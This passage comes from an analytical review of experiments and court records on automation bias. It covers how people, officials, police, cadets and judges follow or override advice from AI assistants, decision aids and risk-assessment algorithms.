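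The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers, such as 10 cents, were ones that people tend to give without help. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it averages over people who opened the assistant and people who didn't. Participants opened it on 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong. If they got 45.8% right on the rest, like the group with no assistant, they got about 19% right when they opened it. The assistant may not have caused all of that difference, since people who ask for help may already be worse at these questions.

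Shaw and Nave classified responses from all three experiments in cases where someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. People followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They rejected it and found the right answer in 19.7%, which counts as offloading, and rejected it but still got the question wrong in 7.1%. This classification relies on people's answers to infer how they were thinking. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball question, made the usual mistake and then saw the assistant make it too would count as having surrendered, even though she had reasoned for herself and taken the assistant's answer as confirmation. People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, and people with higher scores on a reasoning test followed fewer in the first experiment. Both patterns are compatible with surrender, but people who reason less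 well would also agree with more wrong answers after thinking about them.

### Time limits

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them 30 seconds per question and the rest no time limit. Among those who consulted the assistant, people with the limit followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, and people without it followed 74.6%. This doesn't match the theory in the previous section, which predicts that people in a hurry will check less and therefore accept more wrong answers.

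The time limit did make people less accurate. Without the assistant, their accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy on the questions where it was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. In the pooled data, the share of cases in which people rejected a wrong answer and got the question right fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2%, while the share in which they rejected it and still got the question wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading. A simpler description is that people in a hurry were about as willing to reject a wrong answer but less able to find the right one.

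The pathology experiment produced a fairly similar result. Time limits did not make the experts switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth. The experts also relied on the AI more under time limits. The difference in severity comes from a simple comparison of averages among only 38 errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Some other studies have found that time pressure increases dependence on automation, while others have found that it reduces it.

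A time limit can also make good advice more valuable. Frequent users with 30 seconds and a correct assistant got 71.3% of questions right, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time and no assistant. For an agency with a long queue, time pressure can therefore increase both the benefit of an accurate tool and the risk of an inaccurate one.

### Incentives and feedback

In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. About half received 20 cents for each right answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The rest received neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

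| | Wrong answers followed, if consulted | Correct without the assistant | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 80.0% | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Incentives and feedback | 57.7% | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with incentives and feedback rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without them. They also followed slightly more right answers, so they hadn't just become suspicious of the assistant. Shaw and Nave describe this as a reduction in cognitive surrender, which is accurate by the measure in the first column of the table.

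The other columns are less encouraging, because incentives and feedback improved accuracy by 14.8 percentage points when the assistant was wrong but by 21.8 points when there was no assistant. A wrong assistant left people 18.7 points below their unaided performance with incentives and feedback, compared with 11.7 points without them. Each person answered only one question without the assistant, so these gaps are imprecise, and the difference between them could be chance. But incentives and feedback seem to have made people try harder at everything, and there is no sign here that they reduced the harm relative to what people could have done alone.

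The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The money raised L, the loss from a missed error, by 20 cents and a small chance of 20 dollars. The feedback showed people that the assistant was often wrong, which should have raised r. An agency could fairly easily reward careful work, but it could give similar feedback only if it learned the right answer soon after each decision.

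### Effect sizes under different benchmarks

The three experiments with the fullest numbers give very different impressions depending on the comparison.

| | Wrong advice followed | Correct where the system failed, with and without it | Correct overall, with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight simulation | 65% of wrong instructions | 59% and 97% (unannounced events) | 89% and 84% |
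| *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology | 38 of 560 assessments, counting only overturned right answers | Not comparable | More accurate with AI |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 80% of wrong answers, when consulted | 31.5% and 45.8% | About 51% and 46% |

Participants performed better with the system than without it in all three, even with the assistant that was wrong half the time. But their accuracy rose by only about 5 points with the assistant, while their confidence rose by 11.7.

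These figures give a rough estimate of the error rate above which people do better without a system. In the flight simulation, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events where it was right and lowered it by about 52 on events where it was wrong. If students reacted the same way at every error rate, the aid would do more harm than good once it was wrong on more than about 20% of events. The assistant raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so on the same assumption its threshold would be about 64%. The assumption is unrealistic, because people would presumably notice a system that was wrong most of the time. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. If missing a failed engine matters more than missing ten routine events, the aid becomes harmful at a much lower error rate.

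The flight simulation provides the strongest evidence that people relied on an aid more than was warranted. Students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid wasn't, so they had no good reason to follow an instruction that the gauges contradicted. It is harder to judge whether the AI assistant's users relied on it too much. They could have worked out the answers themselves, but nobody had told them that the assistant would be wrong half the time, and a person who knows that such assistants usually solve short puzzles might reasonably not check. The pathologists had nothing as reliable as the gauges to consult, so it isn't clear what they should have done differently.

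None of these three experiments had a comparison group that received the same advice from a human, so they can show that people defer too much to a computer, but not that they would defer less to a colleague.

### From the laboratory to the office

The finding that best applies to officials is that an automated aid can make people miss evidence they would otherwise have noticed. Skitka's comparison supports this directly, and wrong advice also lowered accuracy among radiologists, air traffic control participants and people solving puzzles online. Officials differ from these groups, but there is no obvious reason they would be immune. It is less clear how large the effect would be among them. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents Shaw and Nave's findings as significant for anyone who manages people, but Shaw and Nave themselves caution that controlled experiments on one kind of reasoning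 may not generalise to everyday settings.

The participants' mistakes harmed nobody. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people reject more wrong advice when they have something to gain and can see the results, so a caseworker who knows that a family may lose its rent money could be more careful than a student solving a puzzle. But participants also had nothing to fear from rejecting the advice. An official may have to explain an override to her manager, which discourages her from rejecting advice, and an experiment without managers can't measure that effect.

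The systems in these experiments also made errors far more often than most software an agency would buy. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events, and Shaw and Nave's assistant on about half of the questions. People who see a mistake every few minutes are regularly reminded to check. An official whose system is wrong once in 200 cases gets few such reminders, and Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that she will pay little attention if the system performs steadily. She might therefore miss a larger share of the system's errors than the students did, but make fewer mistakes in total. These experiments don't show that officials get 65% or 80% of their decisions wrong, because those percentages apply only to cases where the system has already failed.

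Most participants used the system for an hour or two, or on only seven questions. That is long enough for attention to drift, but far too short for people to lose a skill or for an office to reorganise its work around the software. Longer use could also reduce automation bias, if officials learn which kinds of case the system handles badly.

Whether officials learn depends on feedback, and the experiments probably give too optimistic a picture of this. Participants in the third experiment learned within seconds whether they had been right, and they still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they consulted. Officials often find out much later or not at all. A police officer who lowers a man's risk rating learns something if the man attacks again, but if there is no further attack, the officer can't tell whether the rating was right or the man had no opportunity.

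The experiments also made checking unusually easy. The gauges were always right and on the same screen as the aid, and the puzzles took only a little arithmetic. An official often has to check a recommendation against an incomplete file, a claimant's account and her own impression, any of which may be less reliable than the software. She will probably catch fewer errors than these participants could have caught by checking, and it will be harder to establish afterwards that she should have caught the ones she missed.

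## Experiments with civil servants, police and military cadets

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) report three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with citizens and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision after receiving the same advice from either an algorithm or human experts. This allowed a test of whether people defer more to software than to a human adviser. The flight, pathology and puzzle experiments couldn't show this, and none of them tested officials.

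### Identical advice from software and from experts

Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc told about half of the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

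The teachers scored 4, 6 and 8. The one who scored 4 always had a positive or mixed evaluation, and one of the others had the negative evaluation. A participant who dismissed the teacher who scored 4 therefore followed the score despite contrary evidence. The scenario resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record. Ordinary citizens are realistic participants because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards.

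| | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed the score about equally often whether it came from an algorithm or from experts. The two citizen samples together were large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 5 percentage points, so a smaller preference for the algorithm may exist. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm's score than the experts' score.

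A few weeks before the civil servants took part, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal explains their wariness. They note that among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% for the algorithm and 8.8% for the experts) and not statistically significant. This is fairly weak support, since the gap is still in the same direction and a group of 498 is too small to rule out a real difference.

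None of the three samples showed automation bias, in the sense of following an algorithm more than identical advice from a human. But the task left out most of what is supposed to cause it. The contrary evidence sat next to the score in a small table, so checking took almost no effort, and participants had no other work to distract them. They also made a single decision with a system they had never used, whereas Skitka's students spent over an hour with an aid that was usually right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc similarly suggest that pilots and clinicians have long worked with reliable automation, and that officials may defer more once they have too.

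The scenario also has no correct answer, so it can't show whether participants relied on the score too much or too little. If the score really was 95% accurate, most of those who rejected it gave up a very good predictor for a few lines of text of unstated accuracy. But the claim of 95% accuracy is vague, and a personnel officer may know things about a teacher that a score leaves out.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

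The March 2020 experiment also tested selective adherence. For about half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the others, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected people to follow a low score more readily when it fitted a negative stereotype. They also expected an algorithm to make this worse, because its apparent neutrality could give people an excuse to act on a prejudice. They repeated the test with the civil servants, and in both cases analysed only participants of Dutch descent.

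| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, experts' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

With both kinds of advice combined, 12.3% of citizens dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This is weaker evidence of selective adherence to algorithms than it sounds, though researchers cite it as such. The difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042) but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). The one-sided test is defensible because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction in advance. Nearly all of the difference comes from people who thought that human experts had produced the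 score. Going by the percentages, 12 of them dismissed the teacher with the Dutch surname and 25 dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname. Among people given the algorithm's score, the numbers were 23 and 22, in groups of slightly different sizes. The sample is too small to establish that the two kinds of advice had different effects, but it contains very little direct evidence that people follow software selectively.

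The design also cannot separate plain discrimination from selective adherence, because El Amrani always had the lowest score. A participant who would have dismissed her whatever her score looks the same as one who found a low score more convincing because of her name. To tell them apart, some participants would have to see her with a good score or no score. Experiments by Green and Chen (2019), which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise, come closer to separating the two. American laypeople predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with and without an algorithm's assessment. They adhered to the assessment more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

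Civil servants showed the opposite pattern from the Dutch citizens. Only 5.0% dismissed El Amrani, compared with 8.3% who dismissed a teacher with the same score and a Dutch surname. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two samples differ so much (a rough comparison of the published odds ratios gives p of about 0.004). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations:

- Professional training may help civil servants to overcome prejudice. They doubt this, because other research has found discrimination among highly educated professionals, including in public offices.
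- Civil servants may have wanted to look fair. The panel that invited them had links to the government, and surveys often fail to detect discrimination for this reason.
- The benefits scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc find this the most plausible.

The effect of the surname was about the same size for both kinds of advice, at 3 to 4 percentage points. This suggests that civil servants were reacting to the risk of ethnic discrimination in general and not to algorithms in particular. But a desire to look fair would explain the result as well as the scandal does, and a prominent scandal about discrimination would probably strengthen that desire. The results don't show how civil servants treat real claimants when no researcher is watching, or how long any effect of the scandal lasted.

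### Advice that fits an officer's experience

People can also be selective about which advice they trust when no stereotype about a group is involved. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether police officers trust advice more when it agrees with their professional judgement. In 2021 they gave 124 Dutch officers short scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers chose one of two locations where they could help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of the locations.

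Selten and his co-authors interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location their colleagues would favour. For example, officers said that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by the highway in fast cars, so a recommendation to go to the location near the highway fitted their experience. Some participants also received a short explanation of the recommendation.

Officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Advice that fitted their experience was rated about 5.3 on average, with or without an explanation. Advice that didn't fit averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Whether the advice fitted their experience had a statistically significant effect, estimated at 0.38 points, but whether it came with an explanation did not. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and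 that AI systems don't overturn their intuitive judgements.

This conclusion goes further than the trust ratings justify. Officers didn't dismiss advice that contradicted their experience, since they still rated their trust in it well above the midpoint of 4. The link between trust and decisions was also weak. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, so the 0.38-point difference corresponds to about 10% higher odds, enough to raise the share of recommendations followed from 50% to 52%. Whether advice fits officers' experience could also influence their decisions in ways that the trust scale doesn't capture, but a difference in trust this small is weak evidence that they will refuse to change their minds.

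It can also be rational to trust confirming advice more. Suppose an officer's experience tells her that there is an 80% chance the robbers will take the highway, and that the system, working independently, is right 80% of the time. If it also picks the highway, the chance that it is right rises to 94%. If it picks the other route, the chance falls to 50%. She should therefore trust the conflicting recommendation much less, and she would show confirmation bias only if she trusted it less than the 50% chance justifies. The scenarios had no correct location, so the results can't show whether participants who trusted confirming advice more were being rational or biased.

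The experiment had no human adviser either. Officers might react in exactly the same way to a colleague who disagreed with them.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

The best evidence on soldiers comes from a study in which Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a task with a right answer. Horowitz and Kahn had designed the task for *Bending the automation bias curve* (2024), a survey of 9,000 adults across the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

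Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds they answered, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether participants heard that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

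Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, where beginners with a little knowledge become overconfident. Kahn and her co-authors compared the cadets only with the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
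| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9% is 20 out of 516 rounds, and the 9.0% is 143 out of 1,592. These totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice, but the advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The paper's regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, uses only rounds in which the advice was wrong. Halving the totals gives nearly the same result, 7.8% and 18.0%. The higher figures are the better measure of how often people follow a wrong recommendation.

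The rates for correct advice have a more serious problem. If the advice was correct in half of the rounds, then rejecting correct advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of all rounds means that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. This is probably because the paper counts someone as following advice only if she switches her answer. A cadet who correctly identifies a friendly aircraft and then gets the same answer from the AI has no reason to switch, so she probably counts as having rejected correct advice.

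Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that their measure can't separate participants' distrust of the system from confidence in their own first answers. They still conclude that both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. That may be true, but these numbers don't establish it. A proper test would count only the rounds in which a participant's first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

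The same problem affects the results for wrong advice, where it may hide some of the cadets' advantage. Wrong advice can make an answer worse only if the person was already right, and cadets were probably right more often. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. If those rates had carried over to the easier rounds, wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer in about 199 cadet rounds and 414 public rounds. Cadets would then have switched to a wrong answer in about 10% of those rounds and the public in about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the aircraft clearly.

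Like the Dutch participants, the cadets and the matched public showed no automation bias when their responses to AI advice were compared with their responses to the same advice from a human analyst. Cadets switched their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, while the matched public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, both groups sometimes gave up right answers for wrong ones.

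Cadets responded to what they were told about testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while matched members of the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Kahn and her co-authors take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That trust was reasonable given what the cadets knew, but the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the label was unrelated to an adviser's real accuracy. An army that wrongly told its officers that a system had passed extensive tests might mislead people like these cadets more than it would mislead the public.

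### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education and instruction in AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches every cadet about AI, and the cadets scored about twice as high as the matched public on AI knowledge. They were also more sceptical of AI, disagreeing on balance that it is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

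The most obvious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. There were only two possible answers, so the public's 52% in practice is about what they would have got by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's errors may not have been over-reliance. The gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. But five practice rounds measure skill poorly, since a person who guessed every time would still get at least four right 19% of the time. The adjustment therefore probably removes only part of the difference in skill.

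The regression also counts against one version of the training explanation, that knowing about AI protected the cadets. If it had, participants with a stronger background in AI should have followed wrong advice less often than otherwise similar participants. The estimated effect of AI background was close to zero, and slightly in the opposite direction. General military training could still have helped, for example by teaching cadets to trust their own observations, but the experiment did not measure this.

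Another problem is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after conversational AI had become widespread. Kahn and her co-authors argue that this hardly matters, because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also say that wider exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background. The same exposure might have made civilians doubt AI advice more too. Surveying a new group of civilians would have settled this more convincingly than arguing that they probably hadn't changed.

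The groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. About 45% of the cadets invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and they may have tried harder than the public. A better test of training would randomly assign some cadets to receive it before the task and others afterwards.

Even if training did help, the experiment measured only commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation. Participants couldn't revise their answers in rounds without a recommendation, so the experiment couldn't show whether they missed something because the system hadn't flagged it. Officers who have learned to question a system's recommendations may still not look for problems it doesn't flag.

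According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis behind the research was that the pressures of battle would make soldiers more inclined to trust faulty output. The online survey's 7-second limit created some pressure, but no lives depended on whether the cadets identified the aircraft correctly. The cadets also hadn't yet served as officers, and they spent about 12 minutes on the whole survey.

### What senior officers say they trust

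Research on more experienced officers has mostly examined their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read several versions of a scenario in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology in a large war, then rated their trust in the technology. The versions varied nine features, such as the technology's purpose and precision, who regulated it, how much control humans kept, and how many civilians died.

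Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more when humans kept some control, when international rules governed it, and when the military used it to collect intelligence rather than to carry out strikes. One officer wrote of trusting AI more for operations such as humanitarian relief than for strikes. Lushenko reports that Miron and colleagues (2025) found that senior British officers weighed largely similar factors.

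Lushenko wrote in an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024), that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines. The 2026 averages suggest reservations but not outright distrust, because even the least precise systems scored above neutral.

Lushenko argues that his results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers distinguish between better and worse systems when they read descriptions of them. But an officer can sensibly prefer a precise system and then stop checking it once she has it, and research on complacency suggests that people check reliable systems least. The scenarios also described outcomes, including the number of civilian deaths, which an officer can't know when she receives a recommendation.

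### Too much trust, too little, or selective trust

Selective trust best describes how these officials and cadets behaved. They mostly kept to their own reading of the evidence and took advice more readily when it agreed with them. More than nine in ten civil servants rejected a supposedly accurate score that conflicted with a written evaluation. Police officers gave somewhat higher trust ratings to advice that fitted their experience. Cadets followed only about one in twelve wrong recommendations. This selectivity is often reasonable. The evidence that officials follow software more readily when its advice fits an ethnic stereotype is much weaker, because it rests on a borderline result among citizens that was reversed among civil servants.

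Neither experiment properly measured whether participants trusted the algorithmic advice too little, so this remains unproven. Civil servants may have undervalued the teachers' scores, and cadets may have rejected advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

Excess trust could still be a serious problem where officials use the same system every day. None of these experiments tested what happens after a system has performed well for months, or when an official has to open another file to find information that contradicts the recommendation.

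Selective trust also limits how useful a human reviewer can be, because she tends to miss the mistakes she would have made herself. Suppose an official and a system each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong, and the official always follows her own judgement. If they share only one mistake, she corrects 9 of the system's 10 errors. If the system was trained on the past decisions of officials like her, and they share 8 mistakes, she corrects only 2.

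## Records of real decisions in courts, child protection, policing and clinics

The officials and cadets in those experiments risked little by making a mistake and had barely used the system. Records of real decisions come from people whose mistakes could harm somebody, and some of them had worked with their system for years. But no researcher chose which recommendations would be wrong, and a case file rarely shows what the official would have decided without the software. The best studies of these records get around these problems by using accidents, such as a computer fault that changed some scores and not others.

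### Separating a recommendation from the information behind it

Suppose a court introduces software that labels a defendant "low risk" and recommends release, and judges then release more people. The judges may have learned something about the defendants from the label. Or they may have already known that these defendants posed little risk, and the recommendation made it easier to act on it. If the court introduces the label and the recommendation on the same day, researchers can't separate these two effects using its records.

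Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where risk scores and recommendations were introduced separately. The state has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In the version Albright studied, officers answered yes-or-no questions about a defendant's record, charge and circumstances, and added up the points. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail, an officer phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to get out.

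In June 2011 a new state law left the risk scoring unchanged but recommended releasing all low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they serve as a comparison group.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, relative to the trend among high-risk defendants.

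She also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Judges heard only the risk level, so a defendant with 13 points was "moderate" and one with 14 was "high", although the two were much alike. Before the law took effect, lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. Judges heard the risk level in both periods, so the extra 6.2 percentage points should be the effect of the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants with 14 points who got lenient bail.

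But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges who were considering the label for the first time. Albright estimated how many by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where defendants on both sides got the same recommendation. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). The label's full effect at the upper line was therefore at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points, and the 20% of cases in which judges newly considered it added at most 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 points. Subtracting 1.6 from 6.2 leaves 4.6, so the recommendation itself had an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%.

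This range uses only central estimates, and the records cover less than three months before the law, so the true range is wider. More persuasive evidence comes from a simpler check of defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about them from the label, yet their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

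### Cover for visible mistakes

If recommendations only told judges how risky a defendant was, the Kentucky law should have changed very little. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation also lowers the cost to a judge of a mistake that people can see. In her model, a judge demands money when

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again. The left-hand side is what the judge expects to lose by demanding money, since some defendants can't pay and stay in jail. The right-hand side is what she expects to lose by releasing the defendant without demanding money. In the model, nobody blames her for misconduct if she demanded money.

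Suppose, using invented numbers, that demanding money has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which would be a loss of 10 to the judge, and that a released defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, which would be a loss of 40 to her. Her expected loss is 5 if she demands money and 8 if she sets lenient bail, so she demands money. If she can say that she followed the state's recommendation, her loss from misconduct might fall from 40 to 20. Her expected loss from lenient bail is then 4, so she chooses it, although she still thinks the chance of misconduct is 20%. In the earlier formula for overrides, this is a fall in L, the official's own loss from following bad advice.

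Albright's direct evidence for this is anecdotal. Judges in New York City routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, someone given a low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment.

But the court data don't measure blame, and other explanations fit them too. The legislature had put the recommendation into law, so judges may have felt bound to respect it. Release without payment may also have become the default, so that judges needed a reason to choose anything else. Albright's wording has become more cautious. The 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* referred to "reputational cover", while Albright's current abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers only to a change in the cost of certain decisions.

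Elections provide a partial test of whether judges follow algorithmic recommendations out of fear of blame, because a mistake could harm a judge more when a vote is near. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon went back to normal, and rates of misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This is consistent with fear of blame, but a judge who wanted to look tough before an election would detain more high-risk defendants even without a recommendation.

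The Kentucky result is strong evidence that recommendations influence officials, but it doesn't show automation bias. The legislature chose a generous threshold for recommending lenient bail. To match what judges were already doing, it would have recommended lenient bail for scores below 4 instead of below 14. Judges who moved towards the legislature's preference weren't necessarily overestimating a computer. Judges also still demanded money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The effect didn't depend on software either. Albright cites earlier research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that arithmetical mistakes in applying ordinary sentencing guidelines changed the sentences that judges gave.

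Changing bail decisions may not change the number of people in jail much either. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) found that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that an earlier paper by Albright found that racial gaps widened in Kentucky after the reform, partly because judges in whiter counties complied more, and partly because judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This looks more like selective adherence than anything in the Dutch surname experiments, although judges also heard details of each case that the score left out.

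### Judges who override the algorithm

Kentucky's records show that judges respond to recommendations, but not whether they would do better to ignore them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) examined that question using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from 2016 to 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The software recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

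To find out whether these overrides were wise, a researcher needs to know what would have happened otherwise. If a judge releases somebody against the software's advice, the outcome is on record. If she detains somebody the software would have released, there is no outcome to record, because a person in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm therefore depends on how the detained defendants would have behaved, and ranges from 98% if all of them would have behaved well to zero if all of them would have misbehaved.

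Angelova and her co-authors narrowed this down by using the court's rota. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges was close to random, so strict and lenient judges dealt with similar people. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants and 12% of those misbehave, while another releases 90% and 13% misbehave. A line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if the court released everybody. They drew such a line through the results of all 62 judges and got 14.7%. They then repeated this for defendants below each score cut-off to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released only that group.

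Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a judge who is more lenient than the recommendations isn't marked down for it. She does worse than the algorithm only if she picks the wrong people to release.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, they raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% would have done better by choosing at random, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (roughly 41% to 97%).

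Judges can do worse than random at choosing whom to detain and still prevent some misconduct. Out of every 1,000 people arrested, these judges released 830, of whom 15.9%, or about 132, misbehaved. If the court had released everybody, about 147 (14.7%) would have misbehaved. The 170 detentions therefore prevented about 15 incidents, which suggests that only 9% of the detained people would have misbehaved, a lower rate than among those released. Given the error in the 14.7% estimate, the true share could be as high as about 20%. The safest conclusion is that these judges were about as good as chance at choosing whom to detain.

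Judges might have had aims other than preventing misconduct in general, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When they replaced part of the extrapolation with worst-case and best-case assumptions, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. However, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have.

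A more important limit here is that the comparison can't detect automation bias. A judge who approved every recommendation without reading the report would match the algorithm exactly and do better than about 90% of her colleagues. If the report contained clear evidence that the software was wrong about somebody, she would miss it, but the difference between her and the algorithm would still be zero because both would make the same mistake.

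The judges also had little information apart from the report. They usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. An official who has interviewed someone for an hour might have much better reasons to override the recommendation.

### What the better judges did differently

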